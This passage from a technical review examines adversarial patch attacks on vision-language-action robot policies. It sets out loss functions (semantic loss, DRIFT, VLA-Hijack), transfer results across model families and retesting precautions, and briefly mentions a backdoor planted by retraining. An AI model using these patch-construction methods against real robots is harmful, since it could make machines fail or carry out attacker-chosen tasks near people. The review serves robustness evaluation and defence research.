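The added term is needed because the first term depends only on how the similarities compare with each other. Suppose the clean embedding of the bowl's square has a similarity of 0.9 to every square in the patched frame. Lowering all these similarities to 0.1 would make the bowl much harder to recognise, but it would not change the first term.

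The semantic loss acts halfway through the language model. For each training frame, Pang and colleagues prepare words for the object, its attributes and its position, such as "bowl", "black" and "next to the plate". They then measure how much evidence for each word the image squares contain. If h_i is the normalised internal state of square i, and w_q is the vector that the model uses to predict word q in its output, the evidence is

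$$
s_i(q) = h_i \cdot w_q
$$

This technique, called a logit lens, treats an intermediate state as if it were the model's final one. A high score for "bowl" means the state already points towards predicting that word. The loss pushes the evidence below its value in the clean frame and below a fixed low target, and gives most weight to the squares where the clean evidence was strongest.

Pang and colleagues call this loss "instruction-grounded", but Prismatic processes the image before the instruction, so the states of the image squares can't depend on what the instruction says. As they explain, the instruction only helps select the words. The loss therefore suppresses recognition of things that instructions tend to mention. It doesn't directly attack the step where the model connects an instruction to the scene.

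#### Results on two descendants

The semantic loss alone lowered success rates by 7.6 points more than noise did on OpenVLA and 11.1 points more on UniVLA, a little over half the effect of the vision loss. Adding it to the vision loss increased the drop by only about 2 points on each policy, but the increase appeared in all eight combinations of policy and LIBERO suite. The order of optimisation may also matter. When Pang and colleagues applied both losses from the start, OpenVLA kept a success rate of 47.0% on Spatial, compared with 42.0% under the vision loss alone, although that difference could be chance.

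The patch worked about equally well on UniVLA and OpenVLA, even though UniVLA was trained separately and has a different action head. This would be hard to explain by a quirk of robot training or of one action head. The simplest explanation is a weakness that both models inherited from Prismatic.

Pang and colleagues also traced the disturbance through OpenVLA by comparing its internal states with and without the patch. The states became more alike between the projector and the first layer of the language model, because the many clean squares diluted the effect of the patch, and then diverged again in deeper layers. The optimised patch disturbed the states more than noise did at every point they measured. The final difference in predicted movements was surprisingly small, with similarity scores of 0.48 for the optimised patch and 0.52 for noise, which corresponds to an average error only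 about 12% larger with the optimised patch. But on the same suite, success fell from 66.2% with noise to 39.0% with the optimised patch. Small errors probably accumulate over a rollout, or occur mostly when precision matters, such as when closing the gripper.

### Three proxies for one victim

Pang and colleagues also made patches on two other vision-language models and tested those patches on OpenVLA to find out how much using the right ancestor matters. The loss columns show OpenVLA's average success rate, which was 48.98% with a noise patch.

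| Proxy | Vision encoder | Language model | Vision loss | Semantic loss | Both | Excess drop, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Llama 2 | 35.5% | 41.4% | 33.2% | 15.8 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CLIP | Llama 2 | 44.58% | 44.9% | 43.78% | 5.2 points |
| PaliGemma-3B | SigLIP | Gemma | 49.03% | 49.8% | 48.73% | 0.3 points |

LLaVA-1.5 has the same type of language model as OpenVLA but a different encoder, and its patches had a third of the effect of those from Prismatic. A similar language model is therefore not enough for strong transfer. The two language models aren't identical, since LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2. The remaining 5.2-point effect is about three standard errors if each average comes from 2,000 rollouts, but more than half of it comes from the Spatial suite.

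This may seem to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that text attacks transferred better between models with the same language model, while the encoder made little difference. But text goes straight into the language model, whereas a patch has to pass through the encoder and projector first, so it makes sense that different shared parts would matter for the two kinds of attack.

Pang and colleagues conclude from the comparison of Prismatic and LLaVA that the shared encoder matters. It probably does, but three proxies can't isolate it:

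- Prismatic also shares its projector with OpenVLA, and the encoder, projector and language model all come from the same training run. Any of these could explain its advantage over LLaVA.
- PaliGemma has a SigLIP encoder, so it shares more of OpenVLA's vision system than LLaVA does, yet its patches transferred worse. Perhaps DINOv2 is the vulnerable half of OpenVLA's encoder, or perhaps the two versions of SigLIP have diverged in training.
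- The proxies differ in size and image resolution as well. PaliGemma has three billion parameters instead of seven, and LLaVA enlarges each image before processing it.
- The PaliGemma patches may simply be bad patches. They did little to π0.5 either, although that policy descends from PaliGemma, so no result shows them working on any policy.

The most important missing test is one using a proxy with OpenVLA's encoders but a different language model. The small Prismatic model behind CronusVLA 0.5B is a candidate. If patches made on it worked well on OpenVLA, sharing the encoders would be enough for transfer. If they failed, the next step would be to retrain only Prismatic's projector, from a new random seed, and make patches on the result. A large loss of transfer would then suggest that transfer depends on the projector. All these patches should first be shown to work on their own proxy,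 for instance by checking how much they change its answers about an image.

### Transfer between versions of one model

Even two versions of the same policy can differ enough to weaken a patch. Huang and colleagues attack policies that produce an explicit plan before they move, such as a path drawn over the image or a written subtask. Their patch changes the plan so that the robot performs a task the attacker chose, for example picking up a can when the user asked for an orange. They count an attack as successful only if the robot completes the attacker's task, so their success rates are not comparable with ordinary failure rates. Each patch targets one pair of tasks, so it is universal across object layouts but not across tasks.

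The paper reports two transfer tests. In one, the researchers made patches on a MolmoAct checkpoint fine-tuned on RT-1, a collection of robot recordings, and tried them on the pretrained checkpoint without that fine-tuning. In the other, they made patches on a version of the policy InstructVLA that does not receive the robot's state as an input, and tried them on a version that does. The path score compares the arm's trajectory with the attacker's task and the user's task. A score of 1 means the arm follows the attacker's task, and −1 means it follows the user's.

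| | Noise patch | Version used to make the patch | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, attack success | 0.97% | 48.05% | 18.39% |
| MolmoAct, path score | −0.377 | 0.329 | 0.170 |
| InstructVLA, attack success | 3.39% | 33.10% | 9.20% |
| InstructVLA, path score | −0.328 | 0.160 | −0.170 |

With the noise figures from Huang and colleagues' main experiment subtracted, 37% of the attack success carried over for MolmoAct and 20% for InstructVLA. By the path score, the shares are 77% and 32%. So on MolmoAct, the patch still pulled the arm most of the way towards the wrong object, but the robot completed the attacker's task much less often.

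Overfitting is one possible reason. Another is that the victim checkpoint may be less skilled. If it often fails to pick up a can when its user asks, it will also often fail when an attacker tries to make it do so. A transfer test of a targeted attack therefore needs each checkpoint's clean success rate on the attacker's task.

Huang and colleagues warn that companies often fine-tune public checkpoints for private use, which would let attackers prepare patches on the public version. However, their MolmoAct test transfers patches from the fine-tuned checkpoint to the pretrained one. Xu and colleagues test transfer from the original model to the fine-tuned one in their appendix, and found that between 17% and 53% of the optimised effect survived fine-tuning.

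### How many victims "universal" requires

A claim that one patch is universal across models needs at least six victims. For a patch made on OpenVLA, a reasonable set would be:

- OpenVLA itself, to confirm that the patch works.
- OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, to show how far the effect extends within the family.
- π0.5, MolmoAct and Octo, which differ from OpenVLA and from each other in ancestry and design.

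All six policies should attempt the same tasks with the patch in the same places, and each needs its own noise control. A policy that has no checkpoint for those tasks can be fine-tuned first. In *CronusVLA*'s comparison, for example, Octo averages a 75.1% success rate on LIBERO after fine-tuning, which is high enough to show a drop caused by the patch.

The researcher should also make a new patch on each of the three unrelated victims. Where the OpenVLA patch fails, this would show whether only that patch fails or the victim may be robust to the method altogether. Repeating the test with a proxy from another family, such as π0.5, would show whether the result depends on OpenVLA being an unusually good or bad proxy.

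The claim should depend on the worst result among the unrelated victim models, because a few close relatives of the proxy can raise the average, as they did for Fu and colleagues. Three successes on three unrelated models are still a small sample. Even if those models were a random selection of all model families, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of families on which the patch works would start at 29%. It would be safer to name the victim models in the title than to call the attack "universal".

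None of the attacks discussed so far meets this standard. Lu and colleagues tested one victim model outside the Prismatic family, π0, and found a six-point drop on simulated frames, but they had no noise control. Fu and colleagues tested no models outside the family. Pang and colleagues tested one, and their patches had little effect on it. The evidence does support the narrower claim that a single patch can work on several descendants of Prismatic.

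These four groups, including Huang and colleagues, tested publicly released models, so their results provide little direct evidence about closed commercial policies. Pang and colleagues point out that their attack becomes much weaker if the attacker doesn't know the ancestor. A company with a private policy knows the ancestor, so it can run the most relevant test itself by making patches on that model and comparing them with noise on its own robot. If the company fine-tuned a public policy instead of a vision-language model, it should also use that policy as the proxy, because an attacker could do the same.

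## Policies that generate actions by flow matching

Most patches made on other models do little to π0 and π0.5. UPA-RFAS lowered π0's success rate by six points on simulated frames, and patches made on PaliGemma hardly affected π0.5. But patches made with the policies' own weights have since caused both to fail almost every time, so these small effects don't show that flow matching, or anything else, makes the policies robust.

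### From noise to an action chunk

π0 and π0.5 output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, instead of one movement at a time. The robot performs the first few (five in the simulated tests of Tae and Lee), and then the policy takes a new camera frame and generates another chunk.

During training, the network receives demonstrated chunks mixed with random noise. Write A for a demonstrated chunk, ε for an equally long list of random numbers, and τ for the flow time, which runs from 0 to 1. The mixture is

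$$
A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon
$$

As τ increases, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the chunk, with velocity A − ε. The network v_θ learns to predict this velocity from the mixture and the observation o, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the robot's measured state. Its predictions for all possible mixtures form the velocity field.

When the robot is running, there is no demonstrated chunk to aim for. The policy starts from pure noise, computes the velocity, moves a short way in that direction and repeats. With K equal steps, known as Euler steps, each update is

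$$
A^{\tau + 1/K} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{K}\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)
$$

π0 and π0.5 use ten steps by default, and the result of the tenth is the action chunk. The observation stays the same throughout.

Later steps can correct an error made in the first step, but not one repeated at every step. Suppose a chunk contains a single number, the right movement for the scene is 0.2, and the noise is 0.7. A perfectly trained network predicts the velocity (0.2 − A^τ)/(1 − τ), which is −0.5 at every step, so ten steps of −0.05 lead to 0.2. Now suppose a patch makes the network predict velocities toward −0.4 instead. If the patch affects only the first step, the number drops to 0.59 instead of 0.65, but the other nine steps still lead to exactly 0.2. If the patch affects all ten steps, the result is −0.4.

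Denoising therefore corrects errors in a partly denoised action, but not errors in the target it is moving toward. A sticker on the table can cause the second kind of error throughout denoising because it stays in the observation for all ten steps. Real policies are also more complicated than this example because several movements may suit the same scene. If the arm could reach the bowl from the left or the right, a small early error might switch the chunk from one approach to the other, and the later steps would complete the new movement instead of reversing the switch.

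### Two explanations for π0.5's resistance

The idea that flow matching makes policies robust comes from tests with ordinary disturbances. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) compared policies under 17 of them, including blurred images, reworded instructions and random errors in the movements. π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9% and π0-FAST, a version that outputs discrete tokens, by 5.1%. Since π0 and π0-FAST are built on the same vision-language model, the paper suggests that the action head explains the 5.1% gap. Even if it does, resisting such disturbances is weak evidence that a policy would resist a pattern optimised against it.

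Pang and colleagues extend the idea to attacks and suggest two reasons why their PaliGemma patches did so little to π0.5. Training π0.5 changed a large share of PaliGemma's parameters, so the internal features that the patches disrupt may be different. The repeated denoising steps may also smooth out a perturbation before it affects the movements. Their experiments didn't vary the amount of fine-tuning or the number of denoising steps, so they don't test either explanation directly.

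The table shows π0.5's success rates for the strongest of the PaliGemma patches and for a UADA patch made on OpenVLA with real recordings.

| Patch on π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.2% | 92.6% | 96.6% |
| Noise | 95.6% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Strongest from PaliGemma | 95.8% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 82.0% | 92.2% |
| UADA from OpenVLA | 90.6% | 83.2% | 86.4% | 71.4% | 82.9% |

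The PaliGemma patches may have had some effect. On Long, π0.5's success rate was 1.8 to 7 points lower with each of the six kinds than with noise. The UADA patch did far more damage, with an excess drop of 17.6 points on Long and 15 on Object.

The smoothing explanation has trouble accounting for this, because the UADA patch went through the same denoising steps as the others. The fine-tuning explanation is still possible, since it only concerns patches made on PaliGemma, but it doesn't explain why a patch from an unrelated model works better. Pang and colleagues also didn't make any patches on π0.5 itself, so a weak result could mean either that π0.5 is hard to attack or that these particular patches are poorly suited to it.

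### DRIFT attacks the first denoising step

Tae and Lee did make patches on π0 and π0.5. They argue that earlier attacks, including EDPA and UADA, failed because their losses ignored the denoising process. Their attack, DRIFT, instead maximises the change in velocity at the first step. If o⁺ is the observation with the patch in it, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRIFT}}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\,\big\| v_\theta(\varepsilon, o^{+}) - v_\theta(\varepsilon, o) \big\|^2
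$$

Both velocities start from the same noise, so any difference between them comes from the patch. The patch sits at a fixed place in the wrist camera's view, over the gripper. It covers about 2% of that image for π0 and 8% for π0.5, which needed a larger patch. Although Tae and Lee used only frames from the Spatial suite to make the patches, the attack worked on all four suites. (The usual failure was that the gripper closed long before it reached anything.)

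The table gives the relative attack success of each patch.

| Patch | On π0 | On π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| UADA, made on the victim | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA, made on the victim | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT, made on the victim | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| DRIFT, made on the other policy | 24.7% | 8.9% |

All the patches on π0.5 are the larger size. On π0, only EDPA and the transferred patch are.

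The two DRIFT rows show why failed transfer is poor evidence of robustness. The π0 patch harmed π0.5 only about as much as noise did, yet a new patch could make π0.5 fail nearly every task. A single failed white-box attack doesn't show that a policy is robust either, because EDPA had full access to π0.5 and still produced a patch that did less harm than noise.

#### Why attacking more steps can weaken the patch

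On π0, this attack broke nearly every solvable task when it targeted any one of the first six steps, but had almost no effect when it targeted any one of the last four. Surprisingly, targeting several early steps together was less effective than targeting one of them. A patch aimed at the first three steps broke 77.5% of solvable tasks, and one aimed at the first five broke 79.7%.

Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. The loss for several steps is a sum, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the individual steps, each of which gives a pixel change that disturbs that step. The gradients for the first and last steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so a pixel change that disturbs one step tends to reduce the disturbance to the other, and the summed gradient is a compromise between them.

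They measured the conflict by dividing the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the individual lengths. This ratio is 1 when all the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they cancel completely. It was 0.94 for the first three steps, 0.88 for the first five and 0.45 for all ten. They then applied PCGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. The success rate of the five-step patch rose from 77% to 100%, and that of the ten-step patch from 14.9% to 30.9%.

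This explanation is convincing for ten steps but weaker for three. Adding the first three gradients loses only 6% of their length. DRIFT also moves each pixel by a fixed amount regardless of the gradient's length, so any harm must come from a change in the gradient's direction. Part of the gap between one step and three may also be chance, because the results were noisy. The three-step patch broke 77.5% of solvable tasks in one experiment and 92% in another, and on Goal its results had a standard deviation of 27.7 points over three seeds.

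#### Attacks that benefit from later steps

Using every flow-matching step can help an attack on π0.5. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026, a different group from Pang and colleagues) compared two white-box attacks on the model. One measured its loss mainly on the endpoint, meaning the movements the robot was about to perform. The other also penalised staying close to the clean velocities at every step. The attacks were otherwise the same, including the number of optimisation steps.

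The attacks changed the whole camera image by a barely visible amount. When each pixel could change by up to 3 of 255 brightness levels, both attacks lowered the success rate on one Spatial task by 98 percentage points, while random noise of the same strength had no effect. With a limit of 1 level, the attack on all the steps lowered it by 38 points and the endpoint attack by 17. The attack on all the steps had a less clear advantage on two other tasks. With a limit of 2 levels, it lowered the success rate by 35 points on one task and 47 on the other, compared with 22 and 43 for the endpoint attack. The significance tests cover the size of the movement errors, not these drops in success rate.

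The study confirms that π0.5 is easy to break with full access, and that a loss on the finished movements can be enough. It doesn't contradict DRIFT, because it never tested a loss on the first flow step alone. It also used five flow steps instead of ten and recomputed the perturbation every time the policy planned a new chunk, so the attack wasn't universal. A perturbation tailored to one frame may work on several flow steps at once more easily than a patch that must work on hundreds of frames.

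*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that also worked at later steps. Its perturbations steer the robot towards a task chosen by the attacker, such as opening a drawer when the user asked it to push a plate. On a policy that copies π0's design, the robot completed the attacker's task in 88.0% of rollouts when the loss used only flow time 0.25, 92.4% at 0.50 and 91.6% at 0.75. DRIFT's patches stopped working at step times from 0.6 onwards. The sensitivity to early steps may therefore depend on the attack as well as on the policy. Ye and colleagues perturbed the whole image and aimed for particular velocities, whereas DRIFT uses a small patch and changes the velocity in any direction.

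Attacks during training follow another pattern. *FlowHijack* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker plants in the velocity field by retraining the policy. According to Tae and Lee, the attacker has to train the backdoor over a wide range of early steps, because the policy must learn a consistent new velocity field and a narrow range provides too little training signal.

### Does denoising smooth out a patch?

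DRIFT's near-total success shows that ten denoising steps don't protect π0 or π0.5 from a patch well suited to them. Smoothing could still weaken patches that are less well suited, which is closer to what Pang and colleagues claim.

Tae and Lee tested what happens to an early error by showing π0 the patch at a single denoising step and the clean image at all the others. When the patch appeared at an early step, the difference from the clean velocity first shrank and then grew again about threefold. They conclude that the denoising process amplifies early errors.

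The measurement is ambiguous, however, because a difference in velocity can also be a correction. In the one-number example, a patch that affects only the first step leaves the network with a velocity of −0.433 instead of −0.5 for the remaining nine steps. The difference of 0.067 persists to the end, but it brings the action back to 0.2. To tell amplification from correction, the researchers would need to compare the finished action chunks. The attack doesn't depend on which one occurs, because the patch is in view at every step when the robot is running.

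Varying the number of steps tests the smoothing explanation more directly. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes universal patches for small robot policies that have no language model. Each patch pushes the robot's movement in a chosen direction. Some of the policies use diffusion, which also refines noise in steps. The table shows how often the robot moved in the chosen direction.

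| Method and number of steps | Pushing a block | Simulated drone | Simulated navigation | Real wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 100 steps | 98.5% | 99.5% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Diffusion, 3 to 8 steps | 99.0% | 99.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |
| Flow matching | 99.2% | 100.0% | 70.3% | 97.3% |

If each denoising step removed some of the perturbation, 100 steps should remove much more of it than eight, but the differences between the two diffusion rows are all small enough to be due to chance. Yin and colleagues explain that the patch changes the visual features that guide every step, so denoising follows the error instead of correcting it. Their patches covered a quarter of the image, though, and denoising might affect a weaker patch differently.

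The experiments of Ye and colleagues can also be used to compare action heads, because four of their policies use the same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with different heads. The figures below are for object layouts that the attacker did not use, and a success means the robot completed the attacker's task. Random noise scored 0% on all four policies.

| Policy | Action head | Patch | Change to the whole image |
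|---|---|---|---|
| PI, which follows π0's design | Flow matching | 67.2% | 79.6% |
| GR00T | Flow matching | 48.0% | 93.6% |
| LangForce | Flow matching | 68.4% | 81.6% |
| OFT | Regression | 18.0% | 79.6% |

If the smoothing explanation were right, the regression head should be the easiest to attack, because it has no denoising steps. It was the hardest to attack with a patch and no easier than the others when the attack changed the whole image. This makes it unlikely that flow matching generally protects policies, but it doesn't show that flow matching makes them more vulnerable, because the policies differ in more than their heads and the attack uses a different loss for each type.

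The smoothing explanation has a fairly narrow scope. Denoising can correct an error that occurs at one step, as in the one-number example, and it may weaken some perturbations that were not made for the policy. But no experiment so far isolates such an effect for patches. Smoothing also does not explain why the π0 patch fails on π0.5, since the patch still works on π0 after ten denoising steps and π0.5 has the same kind of head. The simplest account is that π0.5 responds differently to the patch's pixels. This also fits Pang and colleagues' first explanation, that training changes a model enough for old patches to stop working.

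### Is the weakness shared?

Tae and Lee conclude that the two policies share a weakness but that attacking them requires different patches. This conclusion matches the last of the four claims that a universal attack might support.

There is good evidence that the patches are specific to the model they were trained on. The larger π0 patch changed π0.5's failure rate by only −1.7 to 6.5 points compared with noise, depending on the suite, and the smaller patch had practically no effect on π0.5 (0.4%). Results in the other direction were more mixed. The π0.5 patch made π0 fail 14.3% of its solvable tasks on Object but 41.4% on Long, which suggests that some of what the patch exploits is common to both models.

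Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with InstructVLA, another flow-matching policy. Their best patch redirected the robot in 72.8% of rollouts on the version they used to make the patch, but in only 12.0% on a version that skips written reasoning and receives the robot's state. Both figures are for the layouts they used to make the patch.

The evidence for a shared flaw is weaker. DRIFT's first-step loss broke both policies, as expected if they share a flaw. But the comparison showing that early steps are more vulnerable than late ones was done only on π0. Repeating it on π0.5 would show whether the two policies fail in the same way. They also share an ancestor and a developer, so a common flaw could come from that shared origin rather than from flow matching. Testing DRIFT on the PI and GR00T policies, which are built on Qwen3-VL, would distinguish between these explanations.

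Poor transfer doesn't rule out a common patch either. DRIFT finds one pattern that works on its proxy, and there may be many others. An attacker could add the losses for π0 and π0.5 and optimise a single patch on both, which Tae and Lee didn't try. If that patch worked on both and then on a third flow-matching policy, the shared weakness would be much more dangerous.

### Retesting with access to the victim

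After a patch fails to transfer, the next step is to make a new one on the victim itself. If that also fails, the policy may be robust, or the attack may be too weak. A few precautions help to distinguish these two cases:

- Keep the new patch the same size and in the same place as the old one. DRIFT's patch sits over the gripper in the wrist camera's view, while Pang and colleagues placed theirs at random in both camera views, so DRIFT's success doesn't show that a patch at a random place could do as much damage.
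- Try losses on the features, on the finished movements and on the denoising steps. A tester who used only EDPA would have declared π0.5 robust.
- Use several seeds, since UADA's results on π0.5 varied enormously from one patch to another.
- Increase the strength of the attack until it works, and report the strength at which that happens.

The last precaution matters because an attack's success can rise abruptly as the patch is allowed to change more, and a test just below the point where this happens would make the policy look safe. When Tae and Lee let each pixel of the patch move from its starting value by up to 5% of the brightness range, the patch broke at most 8.2% of solvable tasks. With a limit of 10%, it broke 97%.

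A tester who can't compute gradients through a policy's denoising steps can still search for an attack by trial and error. *DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) used an image generator to propose natural-looking textures, ran π0.5 with each one in view, and used the results to improve the next proposals. The search also used the policy's attention maps, so it needed some access to the model's internals. The chosen textures lowered π0.5's average success rate to 52.5%, compared with 90.0% for random natural textures in the same place. With only 30 rollouts per suite, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be chance.

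The same retest is necessary after adding a defence. Tae and Lee compressed the camera images as JPEG files, which removes fine detail. At a medium quality setting, the success rate of an existing DRIFT patch fell to 2%. When they optimised a new patch with the compression included, the success rate rose to 28.7%. Compression does help, but much less than the test with the old patch suggested.

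## Attacks on visual grounding

To put a bowl on a plate, a policy has to link the word "bowl" to the right object and locate its gripper. An attack breaks visual grounding if it makes the policy get either location wrong and that error causes the wrong movement. A lower success rate doesn't establish the error or its effect, because a robot can also fail when an attack disrupts the policy's features more broadly. To show that many models share this weakness, researchers would need evidence of both the error and its effect from models derived from different earlier models.

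### Patches that look like grippers

The debate about grounding began when Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. Other researchers have since seen the same resemblance and explained it differently.

Xu and colleagues found arm-like structures in patches from every attack they tried, including EDPA, whose loss doesn't involve movements. They suspect that the vision encoders of these policies overfit to robot arms, because robot datasets are small and a fixed camera shows the arm in every frame. Patches made on π0 looked less like an arm than those made on OpenVLA, which fits this idea because π0 also saw wrist-camera images during pretraining.

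Lu and colleagues think the patches themselves overfit. They describe UADA's gripper-like textures as tied to the proxy's robot and scene, and say their own patch transfers better partly because it doesn't imitate objects. Fu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a policy must locate its own arm in the image, then the object, before it can plan a movement from one to the other. On this view, a patch that resembles an arm exploits a step that all policies share.

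The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Arm-like patches should transfer | A plain picture of an arm should harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patches overfit to the robot and scene (Lu and colleagues) | Worse than other patches | Only policies that see a similar robot and scene |
| Encoders overfit to robot arms (Xu and colleagues) | Between policies trained on similar views | Mainly policies trained on fixed-camera images |
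| Every policy must find its arm (Fu and colleagues) | To all policies | All policies |

Transfer within LIBERO alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because all the victims there control the same simulated arm. But Lu and colleagues' results count against the first prediction. They describe TMA's patches as more abstract than UADA's, yet TMA transferred worse. The OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four suites still succeeded 51.5% and 69.25% of the time under the two TMA patches made on simulated frames, compared with 41.25% under both UADA patches. This doesn't prove that resembling an arm helps, because the objectives differ in more than how their patches look, but the resemblance evidently didn't prevent transfer.

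People also can't reliably tell from a patch's appearance how a model represents it. Wang, Li and Xu compared the model's features for each image square with its features for squares that normally show the robot. UADA's patch produced strongly robot-like features at its own location and changed features little elsewhere, as if a second robot had appeared in the scene. They found similar effects with UPA-RFAS, the patch that supposedly avoids imitation.

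OpenVLA has to find its arm by sight, because it receives only one camera image and an instruction. But Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* that recent policies almost universally receive the robot's measured state as well. A policy could work out its gripper's position from that state instead of from the image. It may still rely on the image, so whether it does has to be tested for each policy.

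### How VLA-Hijack works

Fu and colleagues built their attack, VLA-Hijack, on the idea that policies look for their arm. It tries to suppress the features of the real arm and make the patch look like an arm to the encoder. With p_i for the clean features of image square i and p′_i for its features with the patch in view, the attacker minimises

$$
\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cos(p_i, p'_i)}{\sum_i w_i} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}
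$$

The first term is the suppression loss. It falls as the features move away from their clean values, and the weights w_i determine which squares matter most. The second term, the injection loss, alternates between two versions during optimisation. One moves the patch's features towards words such as "robot", "arm" and "claw". The other moves them towards a, the average feature of the squares that show the real arm:

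$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{vis}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{j\in\Omega} \cos(p'_j, a)
$$

where Ω is the set of squares that the patch covers.

The suppression loss is only weakly specific to the arm, despite its name. Its weights come from the encoder's own attention map, which also highlights other objects, and they range only from 1 to 3. Suppose the arm fills 40 of the 256 squares, each with a weight of 3, and every other square has a weight of 1. The arm then accounts for 120 of a total weight of 336, or 36%, so most of the loss concerns the rest of the image. Wang, Li and Xu observed that VLA-Hijack suppresses the arm's features but also changes features across the whole frame. They suggest that suppressing only the arm may be difficult, but a simpler explanation is that the loss rewards changes everywhere.

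When Fu and colleagues removed the suppression loss in their ablation, transfer to UniVLA fell almost to the level of the older attacks, while removing either version of the injection loss did less damage. They conclude that a visible real arm overrides the fake one. But the result would look the same if the attack worked mainly by disrupting features in general, as UPA-RFAS seems to. Weighting all squares equally, or giving the extra weight to the background, would separate the two explanations, but their ablation doesn't test either.

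The injection loss seems to contribute something, though the attack kept most of its effect when the loss's weight was halved. The average failure rate on UniVLA fell from 74.25% to 64.25%, a drop of about three standard errors with 400 rollouts for each weight.

### One average, three families

Fu and colleagues used OpenVLA's Spatial policy as the proxy to make their main simulated patch, and report an average failure rate of 61.64% on the 11 other policies. Six of those policies failed at least 80% of the time and the other five less than 30%, so none was close to the average. The table shows average failure rates for each family, and the OpenVLA row includes the proxy.

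| Victims | No patch | Noise | Picture of an arm | VLA-Hijack | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four OpenVLA policies | 25.6% | 31.9% | 50.1% | 99.9% | 68.0 points |
| Four UniVLA policies | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 73.6% | 66.7 points |
| Four CronusVLA policies | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 21.1% | 11.5 points |

The failure rate on UniVLA is four times the 18.4% caused by UADA patches from the same proxy. Patches made on the four UniVLA policies also transferred to OpenVLA, where they caused average failure rates of 78% to 96%, but they caused only 14% to 19% on CronusVLA. CronusVLA therefore resists patches from both of the other families, although all three have the same ancestor.

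#### The picture of an arm

The ordinary picture of an arm is the most informative control in the study, because nobody optimised it against any model. Fu and colleagues cite it as confirmation that robot-arm features are "a robust, universal focal point" for these policies, but the results by model family support this only for OpenVLA, where the picture raised the failure rate by 18 points more than noise did. The difference was 3.4 points on UniVLA, mostly from the Long suite, and half a point on CronusVLA, which is well within chance.

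The effect also varied among the four OpenVLA policies. Compared with noise, the picture raised the failure rate by 39 percentage points on Spatial, 17 on Object, 12 on Long and 4 on Goal. All four policies control the same arm, and each would have to locate it before moving. If the policies regularly mistook the picture for the robot's own arm, it should have raised the failure rate substantially in every suite.

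The picture could be a poor imitation, with the wrong angle or lighting for the scene. A fairer test would add a second, realistic arm to the camera image, as Wang, Li and Xu do to evaluate their defence. But if a policy ignores a crude imitation, how it recognises its arm matters, and that can differ between models.

#### What remains of the universality claim

Fu and colleagues claim that every policy needs to see where its arm is, and that one patch can exploit this need in every policy. CronusVLA makes it hard to hold both claims. Either it needs to see its arm and the patch mostly fails to exploit that need, or it doesn't and the need isn't universal. A patch made on CronusVLA itself with the same losses would show which is the case.

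There is reasonable evidence that the arm's features matter for OpenVLA. In addition to the evidence from the picture, UADA lost nearly all its effect when Wang, Li and Xu penalised it for changing the features of the image squares that show the robot. The patch also doesn't depend on the exact look of one robot, since a version made from recordings of a real WidowX arm worked about as well on the simulated OpenVLA and UniVLA policies. The evidence therefore points to a weakness shared by some descendants of Prismatic, the only family Fu and colleagues tested.

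### Is the damage greatest where grounding matters most?

The excess drop, meaning the fall in success beyond that caused by noise, is larger on Spatial than on Long, and Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that their patch disrupts grounding. On OpenVLA, the difference almost disappears when each excess drop is divided by the success rate under noise. The other victim model and the semantic loss provide two more checks. The table gives excess drops in percentage points for patches fitted to LIBERO frames.

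| Victim and loss | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, both losses | 27.2 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| UniVLA, both losses | 29.6 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 30.6 |
| OpenVLA, semantic loss only | 18.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| UniVLA, semantic loss only | 13.4 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 16.8 |

On UniVLA, the drop was slightly larger on Long than on Spatial, even in absolute percentage points. Since the contrast reverses on this closely related model, it can't be a general sign of broken visual grounding.

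The Goal suite is a better place to look, because only the instruction distinguishes its tasks. If the patch cut the link between words and objects, Goal should suffer most. Instead, it lost the smallest share of the successes that survived noise, 23% on OpenVLA and 15% on UniVLA. (Goal tasks might also tolerate less precise movements, which would hide some of the damage.)

In the other suites, the policy may not need the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested policies on LIBERO with the language removed and found that they still performed well, because the scene suggested a familiar task. If the policy ignores the instruction, its failures can't come from misreading it. The large drop on Spatial could come from the gripper missing the correct bowl by a few centimetres.

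Recordings of the failed rollouts could show whether the patch disrupts visual grounding on Spatial, where every scene has two identical bowls. If the patched robot often picks up the wrong bowl, it is mixing up the locations that the instruction uses to tell them apart. If it reaches the right bowl but closes its gripper beside it, it still matches the instruction to the correct object. Pang and colleagues report only success rates, which count both cases as failures.

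#### Attacks that miss the regions the text refers to

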